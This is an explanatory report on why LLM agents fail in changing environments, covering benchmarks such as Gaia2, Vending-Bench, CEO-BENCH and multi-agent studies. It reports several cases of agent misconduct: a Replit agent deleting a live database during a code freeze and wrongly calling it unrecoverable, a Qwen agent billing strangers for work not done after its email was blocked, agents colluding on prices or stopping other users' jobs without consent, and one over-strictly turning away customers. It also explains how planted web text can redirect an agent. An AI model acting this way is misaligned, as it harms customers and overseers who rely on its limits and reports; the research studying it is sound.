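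### Tools that fail or return partial results

When a payment times out, an agent can't tell from the timeout alone whether the payment went through. Trying again may charge the customer twice if it did, and moving on leaves the customer without a ticket if it didn't. The agent could find out with one query by looking up the reservation.

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents make that query. They gave 15 openly available models 12 tasks that involve changing records, such as making a booking or processing a return. The first attempt at the key operation returned an unclear status. Each task had two versions, one in which the operation had worked and one in which it had not.

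| Reply to the key operation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation worked | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation failed | 14 of 180 |

An agent that always assumes success would produce this pattern, because it would do as well as usual when the assumption was right and fail when it was wrong. The 67 completions are therefore little evidence that agents handled the unclear reply well. Agents received such a reply in 310 runs, and in 235 of those they neither managed to look up the affected record nor retried successfully. Zhu and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the data. Three of the models couldn't complete any of the 24 tasks in the full test even under normal conditions, and the best agents may well check more often.

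Partial results are harder to notice than unclear ones. If a search returns the first 20 of 60 flights with no sign that there are more, the agent may offer the customer the cheapest of those 20 when a cheaper one is on the next page. Nothing in the reply gives it a reason to search again. Agents in Kraishan's experiment similarly caught plausible but wrong values much less often than explicit errors.

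### Users who are vague or change their minds

According to Xing and Lin, agents tend to handle ambiguous instructions badly. They either take them literally, which can produce a technically correct result that nobody wanted, or invent the missing details. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks in which plans go wrong partway through. When they removed the simulated user whom agents could ask, every model they tried did worse, and agents more often got stuck repeating failed actions.

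A customer who changes the date halfway through creates a different problem, because the log now contains both dates. Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of 24 tasks that required otherwise identical work. The agent either had the final information from the start or began with an outdated detail and was explicitly corrected when it first used that detail. In 52 of 360 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded only when it had the final information from the start, and in 20 it succeeded only when it was corrected. Since the correction gave no agent an advantage, those 20 are probably mostly chance, and chance would produce some of the 52 too. The net loss of 32 successes, or 9 percentage points, is therefore a better estimate of the harm.

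An agent may remember new information and still not act on it. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which something about a user's life had changed. Models could recognise that an old memory was out of date and still fail to apply the new fact, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true. After a customer moves from Boston to Denver, an agent asked to "book my usual flight home" may still book a ticket to Boston. Agents can also act on outdated plans. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes PM-Bench, a test of remembering to do things at the right time. One kind of failure in this test is carrying out a cancelled or rescheduled task at the original time.

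Tests of this kind depend on a simulated user, which also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues reviewed 100 conversations from the airline test and found that the simulated customer made errors in 47 of them. In 13, the error made the task impossible. An agent's failure rate on that version of the test therefore includes some failures that no agent could have avoided. In the phone test, where the simulated customer's tools limit what it can do, errors made the task impossible in 3 of 50 conversations.

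### Altered websites and planted text

Websites and tools change between runs, and the agent may still rely on what it learned about the old version. Flehmig and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift that affect any AI system. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but the right response is the same, as when an airline moves its search button. A well-trained agent should cope with that. In a semantic shift, the rules change. If "standard fare" used to include a bag and no longer does, an agent can find every button on the page and still give the customer the wrong price.

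*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) studied how often such changes happen to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It examined live tool servers and the release histories of public servers, then introduced a test in which the servers change over time. Well-known tests of web browsing and computer use keep their environments fixed, so they do not measure how well an agent adapts to change.

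Planted text differs from the other sources because someone chooses it to cause a particular error. An agent reads its instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction from the customer. Repeating the query doesn't expose the error because it returns the same sentence, and checking a second page may not help because the same attacker may control it. Failure rates from ordinary tests don't predict how often attacks will succeed, since an attacker can keep trying until something works. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which cover faulty tools and corrections but not attacks.

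Responding quickly to news makes an agent easier to deceive. In the tests by Merimi and colleagues, models changed their plans in at least 91% of cases after receiving decisive news. A customer would want this when the news is true, but the system treated all news as trustworthy, so a forged cancellation notice would probably have had the same effect. Merimi and colleagues recommend verifying the source and asking the user to confirm important decisions.

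### Why uncertainty can fall during a run

An agent's observations bring in information as well as errors, so its uncertainty can fall as well as rise during a run. Immediately after a reliable check shows that the seat is free, the agent's uncertainty about the seat is zero. Ten minutes later, the probability that the seat is still free has fallen to 82%, which corresponds to 0.69 bits of uncertainty. Another reliable check brings the uncertainty back to zero, even if the seat has gone.

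A single observation can also increase uncertainty. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a seat is free, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. It checks a second website that is right 90% of the time, and the site lists the flight as sold out. The agent should now be only 68% sure that the seat is free, and its uncertainty rises to 0.91 bits. If the site had confirmed the seat, uncertainty would have fallen to 0.05 bits. Since confirmation is much more likely, the expected uncertainty after the check is 0.17 bits, less than the original 0.29. In general, as long as the agent's probabilities are right, new evidence about a fixed fact can't increase its uncertainty on average.

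When Oh and colleagues averaged a model's uncertainty over its actions on τ²-bench, the average barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones. In the phone tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than in successful ones, perhaps because some agents had settled on the wrong facts.

### Tests in which time keeps moving

In most agent tests, the environment stays the same while the model thinks. Some tests include a clock that advances only when the agent acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes a testing platform from Meta, gives the example of a simulated vending business in which all new purchases arrive together each morning. In *Gaia2* (2026), Froger, Andrews and colleagues used Meta's platform to build a test in which the clock also runs while the model generates text.

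Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Emails arrive, friends reply and appointments change on a schedule the agent can't see. People wrote 800 scenarios, and another 320 add faults or other agents to some of those. In one scenario, the agent messages several colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. A checker compares every action that changes something, and its timing, with what the scenario requires.

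GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42.1%. The table shows how its results changed with the amount of reasoning it did before acting.

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Carrying out instructions | Adapting to changes | Meeting deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

More reasoning improved GPT-5's decisions but made it miss deadlines. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, its score on deadline tasks at the high reasoning setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%. The score of Claude 4 Sonnet, which responds faster, rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. If the booking agent spent five minutes thinking about three flights, each seat would have a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in that time.

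Another part of the test adds random tool failures, altered tool descriptions and irrelevant messages. GPT-5 at the high setting scored 35.4% on this part, compared with an average of 48.2% across the five kinds of scenario without these faults. The comparison is rough because the version with faults uses only 160 of the 800 scenarios.

These scores are old. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has no entries after September 2025, and the *Gaia2* slides at the ICLR 2026 conference still listed GPT-5's 42% as the best result. How well today's models would do is unknown, but the trade-off between thinking time and deadlines applies to any model that takes time to answer.

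Hui and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in May 2026, on 227 tasks in which prices, seats or routes change partway through. They confirmed that each change broke the obvious plan. In 30 tasks no solution remained, and the right response was to tell the user so. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.4%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 34.5%. Both recognised about half of the impossible tasks but solved only about a quarter of the hardest solvable ones. Models generally coped with expired time windows but did much worse when priorities changed, for instance when an airline moved a flight earlier and the planned transfers no longer worked.

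Agents made three recurring mistakes in failed runs. Sometimes they kept following the old plan, often repeating the same call. In other cases they noticed a problem but misjudged its cause, for example by treating a policy restriction as a badly formatted request. They also changed the plan and stopped without checking that the new one met the user's needs. Every task in the test includes a disruption, so the 35% is closer to the success rate once something has gone wrong, and it doesn't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use.

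Hui and colleagues also gave four models a version of the same tasks without the changes. All four did better, and their ranking changed considerably, so the best model in a static test may not be the best choice for a changing environment. Task length could explain part of the difference, since an agent that has to replan takes more steps and has more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) made a similar comparison for assistants that see through a user's camera. Eight models attempted 120 tasks in a live simulation and in a static version based on recorded images, and they scored higher on the static version. However, some of the static tasks also involved less work. In one live task, the models had to find two bottles of coconut milk and bring them back, while in the static version they only had to say where the bottles were. To separate these effects, researchers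 need to change one condition at a time. The test in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) allows this because it combines hidden state, unreliable observations and changing rules in one environment and lets researchers adjust each one.

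## When the agent's own actions change the environment

The booking agent also changes the environment it works in, and those changes affect what it can do next. Suppose it misreads the date and pays $400 for a ticket on the wrong day. It notices and tries to book the right flight, but the first charge has used up the credit on the customer's card, so the bank declines the payment. The agent tries the customer's other card. Two similar charges within a few minutes trigger the bank's fraud check, which blocks both cards. The agent saw accurate information throughout and responded reasonably to each problem, but the customer now has the wrong ticket and no working card.

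An agent's actions and observations form a feedback loop. Each action changes the environment, which affects what the agent observes next and therefore what it does next. Two agents that start the same task with the same records can soon face quite different situations. Test designers usually start from clean records, so their tests are unlikely to include situations that arise mainly from an agent's own mistakes, such as a customer with two blocked cards.

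Suppose the tests cover only situations that arise in error-free runs, and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving those situations and never returning. After 100 steps, 63% of its runs will be in situations the tests did not cover. If the agent succeeds in 98% of the runs that stay within the tested situations, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 99%, depending on how often the other runs succeed.

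### Predictions that alter what they predict

Machine learning usually assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on the data it will meet. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption. They let the distribution of the data, $D(\theta)$, depend on the model $\theta$ that someone has put into use. The model's expected loss, or "performative risk", is then

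$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example $z$. The model appears twice because it determines both the predictions and the data they are judged on.

Suppose a travel site forecasts what percentage of a flight's seats will have sold by Friday. A higher forecast makes people buy sooner, and the percentage actually sold is 50 plus 0.4 times the forecast. A forecast of 60% leads to sales of 74%. The site raises its forecast to 74%, and sales rise to 79.6%. Repeated corrections converge on 83.3%, where the resulting sales equal the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. If each extra point in the forecast added more than one point to sales, the corrections would continue until the flight was full.

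Their main theorem gives a general condition for this convergence. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ is a limit on how fast the loss's slope can change. The seat forecast meets this condition because its $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 and $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 for squared error. A stable model is not always the best one, because a different model might lead people to behave in ways that are easier to predict.

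Later work brought the idea closer to agents. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) lets the environment's response depend on past events as well as on the current model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies a program that chooses actions in an environment whose rewards and dynamics depend on the program's policy. The paper proves that repeated retraining can still settle on a stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough to policy changes and the training objective penalises extreme solutions.

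These results apply only partly to language-model agents. They concern developers who retrain a model between deployments, whereas the booking agent changes the airline's records within one run, usually without retraining. The transition probabilities $T$ of a POMDP already cover changes to the records. Performative effects arise when $T$ itself changes because people have adapted to the agent. For example, if an airline notices that booking agents always choose the lowest listed fare, it can lower the fare and raise the bag charge. The agents' old success rate then no longer applies, even though neither the model nor the customers have changed.

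### Actions that can't be undone

A test that counts failures gives two agents the same score if they fail equally often, even if one agent's failures cost far more. Suppose two booking agents each get 5% of their bookings wrong, and every ticket costs $400. The first agent buys tickets that the customer can cancel for free within 24 hours, so a mistake caught in that time costs only $20 of staff time. The second buys nonrefundable tickets, so each mistake costs $400. Over 1,000 bookings, each agent makes about 50 mistakes. If customers notice them all within a day, the first agent's mistakes cost about $1,000 and the second's cost about $20,000.

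Whether an action is reversible also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. If customers notice only 90% of the wrong dates within 24 hours, the first agent's mistakes cost an average of $58 each instead of $20, and its total cost rises to $2,900. Other actions can't be reversed at all, such as emailing one customer another's travel plans.

How much an agent checks before acting should depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose reading the booking back catches 80% of errors and costs the customer $5 worth of time and patience. For the refundable ticket, it saves an average of $0.05\times0.8\times\$20$, or 80 cents, so it isn't worth doing if customers would catch every mistake anyway. For the nonrefundable ticket, it saves an average of $16. An agent can also reduce the damage from its mistakes, without making fewer of them, by leaving irreversible actions until last, as in the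 ten-step booking, where every step before the payment is a question or a query.

Agents can be wrong about which actions are reversible. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin posted that the agent deleted the application's live database during a freeze, after being told to make no changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin also posted the agent's account, which said that some queries had returned no data and that the agent had then, without asking, run a command that changes the database. The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and the restore worked.

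The agent therefore treated a destructive command as safe and a recoverable loss as permanent. If Lemkin had believed that the loss was permanent, it would have become so in practice. The sequence of events is well documented, but the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weaker evidence. A model produces such an explanation after the event, in reply to a question, and that explanation may not describe what caused the action. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

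### Small errors in long business simulations

A booking is over in ten steps, so its consequences have little time to affect what the agent does next, but when an agent runs a business, they can affect it for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agents had to find suppliers, order by email, restock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. None of these tasks is difficult on its own. Each model made five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

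Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It also misread the rules and assumed that ten days without sales would end the business, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives about a "critical system failure", and announced that the business had closed. The $2 fee kept leaving its account, and because the agent had recorded the business as closed, it treated the fee as suspicious and tried to contact the FBI.

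The delivery would have corrected the original error within days. Instead, the agent's own emails filled its log with evidence of a crisis, and each true observation then seemed to confirm it. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

The best current models no longer fail this way in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the test to a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Andon Labs, the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year.

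A real shop was harder, partly because its customers adapted. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first version, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But the staff had also grown tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. One employee persuaded the agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for its new manager, and the agent announced that a different employee was now chief executive. Because the agent faced less of the pressure that had cost it money, the profits overstate how much better it had become at resisting pressure.

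*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates this kind of reaction. An agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Satisfied customers improve the company's reputation, which brings in more customers, while a failure in one group of customers can spread to others. A competitor partly follows a preset schedule, but it also raises customers' expectations by 20 to 50% of the agent's quality improvement so far.

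Of the 48 runs by 16 models, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Claude Fable 5 had the best single result of any model, $12.6 million, but went bankrupt in one of its three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. A set of fixed rules with no language model made $15.8 million, but Chen and colleagues had searched for the rules that did best in the simulation, an advantage the agents didn't have.

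Weakening the competitor generally made the task easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and removing it helped a lot. But removing it eliminated the competitor's preset moves as well as its reactions to the agent, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the reactions alone. Stronger models seemed to provoke less of a reaction. The competitor is slower to match improvements aimed at particular groups of customers, and Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development budget on such improvements, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20.

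*AutoVend* (2026) observes in its survey of these tests that final balances are a poor guide to causes. An experiment with real money shows one chain of events more clearly. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None of them earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many unsolicited emails that its email providers blocked it. It then switched to the invoicing service Stripe and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The block was a sensible response to the spam, but it pushed the agent into something much closer to fraud. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Another agent, built on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from the forum Hacker News and emailed them so aggressively that one recipient complained in public.

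The instruction in that experiment set no limits on method, but Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* did, and its results from December 2026 look very different. Three current models each started five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited contact and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

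| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A ranking by profit can therefore favour an agent that avoids the consequences of its actions by taking few of them. The comparison with *Vending-Bench 2* doesn't show that the simulation is misleading, because three days is too short for a reputation to form or for competitors to respond, and most people would also lose money in the first 77 hours of a new business.

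### Errors that pass between agents

When several agents work together, each one's output is part of the others' environment. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, give a simple formula for how errors travel between them, which they use to track uncertainty during a run. Let $u_v$ be the probability that agent $v$ makes an error of its own, $r_p$ the probability that an incoming message $p$ is wrong, and $\alpha_{pv}$ the probability that the agent accepts the message if it is wrong. The agent's output is then wrong with probability

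$$r_v=1-(1-u_v)\prod_{p}(1-\alpha_{pv}r_p).$$

Suppose agents work in a chain and each makes an error of its own 5% of the time. If every agent accepts whatever it receives, the output is wrong 19% of the time after four agents and 64% of the time after 20. If each agent rejects half of the wrong messages, the error rates are 9.0% and 9.5%. The rate levels off for the same reason as when a single agent repairs its mistakes. These figures assume that rejecting a wrong message undoes all the harm. They also assume that errors from different sources are independent, which matters most when agents share a model.

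Suppose three agents each check whether a fare is refundable, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are wrong in about one of every 730 cases where all three agree. If half of each agent's errors instead come from a misunderstanding that all three share, each is still wrong 10% of the time, but they are wrong in about one of every 17 cases where they agree. An observer would see three matching answers either way, so agreement on an answer is convincing only if the agents reach it in different ways.

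Anthropic gave its shopkeeper agent a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that used the same underlying model. Neither agent objected when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds, each of which lost the shop at least as much revenue as a discount. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its manager. A third agent, which made T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

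Agents can also react to one another in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. Suppose two booking agents each need two seats on a flight that has two left, and each puts one seat on hold. Both now see a full flight. If both release their seats after five minutes and try again, they can repeat this until a third customer buys the seats. Agents built on the same model are especially likely to choose the same waiting time. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a case from Andon Labs' tests in which three agents ran competing vending machines and could email each other. The agents began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

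### Teams that work for one organisation

How much anyone can do about these failures depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between agents under a single organisation, agents from several organisations that follow agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. One organisation can change every agent involved only in the first case.

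*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied that case by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all built on the same model. The agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The study ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

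Teams chose saving money over safety, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its gap on one task would have predicted its gap on the other.

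Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the social-psychology term for people's tendency to do less when others could also act. The manager split the program into eight modules. A programmer could finish its own module correctly without ever running the whole program on patient data, and one that noticed missed cases could leave them for another agent. In the sepsis task, averaged across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

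That analysis has a weakness. The model that read the transcripts and recorded these behaviours knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The results of changing the team are better evidence, because Srinivasan and colleagues altered the design themselves:

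- **Review by other agents** did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were specialists, colleagues or the manager. Telling them to look for safety problems did not change this.
- **A group chat** helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two strongest models, and was unreliable otherwise.
- **A safety lead**, one programmer with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, worked well on some models but unevenly on others.
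- **A written safety specification** from the manager had a modest effect. It made agents more cautious in their own modules but did not lead them to test more.
- **The lead and the specification together** brought teams close to the single agent's behaviour in nearly every case. The main exception was Opus 4.6 on the news recommender, where a gap of 8 points remained.

A similar pair of measures also worked best when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. All five models were Claude models, so the ranking may differ for other models.

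### Agents that serve different people

Agents that act for different users may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios across four settings in which users compete for something scarce. Researchers share a budget for running AI models, programmers share the machines that test their code before a release, patients share a clinic's full calendar, and friends share a food order or a holiday booking. Either a single coordinator served all the users, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows what percentage of the best achievable outcome two Claude models reached.

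| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The coordinator sees every request, which partly explains the gap. But teams also failed when one agent had all the information it needed. In clinic scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, some agent ended up with all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed to book the patient in time.

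In the research setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a group's score can improve while individual users lose work they had asked for.

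More communication did not reliably help. In the clinic, where agents could leave notes on patients' records, teams without direct messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of the five models. Opus 5 scored 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them.

Different remedies worked in each setting. A lead agent told to rank jobs by value raised the research teams' results above the coordinator's in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of 16. In the clinic, Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when instructed to insist on a same-day appointment, act on facts from other callers, and book before ending the call. The same-day instruction is close to a statement of what the test rewards, so the result is better evidence for the value of clear priorities than for teamwork.

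The problem with shared orders was timing, because the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the message had reached its context before checkout in only 47 to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues changed the software so that an agent could not check out until it had read its pending messages, then reran orders that had failed. Opus 5 followed the request in 73% of them and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran the orders without the change. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. The message check also doesn't require anyone to have authority over all the agents, only a platform owner willing to enforce it.

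## Why repeated runs of the same task differ

Suppose ten customers in turn ask the booking agent for the same trip, and the airline restores its records after each call. Every run starts from the same state, with the same model and the same instructions. Even so, eight customers might get the right ticket and two the wrong one.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

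Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, a hosted model can give different replies to the same request, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the differences mainly to changing batch sizes. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are nearly tied, the number of other requests can therefore affect which one the model produces. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but a graphics chip that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same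 result each time. In one test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0 gave 80 different replies. With software that removed the effect of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same, although the model ran more slowly.

Agents add other sources of variation. A search may time out in one run and not in the next, and a customer may word the same reply differently. The company that hosts a model can also change the software behind it between runs without telling anyone.

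A single different token can change the result of a run because the model reads everything it has written so far. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied this in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django. It then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

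In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, setting the temperature to 0 delayed the point where runs diverged but did not prevent them from diverging. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56. The spread of scores between evaluations did not shrink for any of the models, and DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the two agent programs tested.

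Runs that differ in wording often take the same action, so other researchers have compared actions instead. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that when runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Ambiguous instructions reduced consistency more than the choice of model did, which suggests that an airline could make its agent more predictable by having it settle the date and airport first. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared ten runs on each of 100 tasks. By the second step, a Llama model's runs had diverged on about half the tasks, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

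The first search query largely determined the path that followed, but not whether the answer was right. Agreement between runs at the second step predicted weakly at best whether the majority answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. AUROC measures how well a signal ranks successes above failures, and 0.5 is chance.

Scores can differ widely between runs when a task has many decision points. In one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times, so its low scores were probably not due to chance.

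### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent attempts each task $k$ times. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. The second, pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with their airline test, is the probability that all of them succeed. If the attempts are independent and the agent succeeds at task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then over $N$ tasks

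$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}.$$

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Its chance of passing all eight attempts at a task, called pass^8, is $0.8^8$, or 17%, and it almost always passes at least one. A second agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, so it passes every attempt on 80% of tasks and at least one attempt on the same 80%, however many attempts it makes. Average accuracy is 80% for both agents, so it doesn't distinguish them. An airline would much prefer the second, because it could find out which requests the agent can't handle and send those to its staff. These two agents have the lowest and highest pass^8 possible with an average accuracy of 80%, which are 17% and 80%.

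The more useful measure depends on whether someone can check the results and discard the bad ones. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent make five attempts and keep one that works, so pass@5 is the relevant figure. A booking agent charges the customer's card on its first attempt, so pass^5 is more useful to the airline. It gives the chance that five customers with the same request all get the right ticket.

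Researchers don't know $p_i$ exactly, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. For pass^k, they calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, because raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ would overestimate pass^k on average. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. The simpler calculation, $0.8^5$, gives 33%.

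Real agents fall between the two extremes. Devstral-2, another programming model, had an average success rate of 63.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. In five attempts, it would therefore solve about 49% of the tasks every time, 27% only some of the time, and 24% not at all. If it had a 63.5% chance of solving each task, it would solve 89% of them only some of the time. METR's repeated runs, described earlier, showed a similar split.

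An agent's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical evaluations of GLM-5.1, a model chosen because it was good enough to finish many tasks but still erratic. Of the 32 test cases, GLM-5.1 passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, because gains on some cases offset losses on others.

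### How far scores move between identical evaluations

Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified ten times each. A configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer runs an old and a new agent once each and the new one scores two points higher, chance alone could explain the gain. At the typical spread they measured, detecting a true two-point improvement takes about nine evaluations of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes about 36.

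Those scores average over 500 tasks, which cancels much of the variation, but that doesn't help someone who needs one job done. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) therefore studied a single task in depth in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave agents a program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They then scored each result on a million flights the agents had never seen, using AUROC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The original program scored 0.7148.

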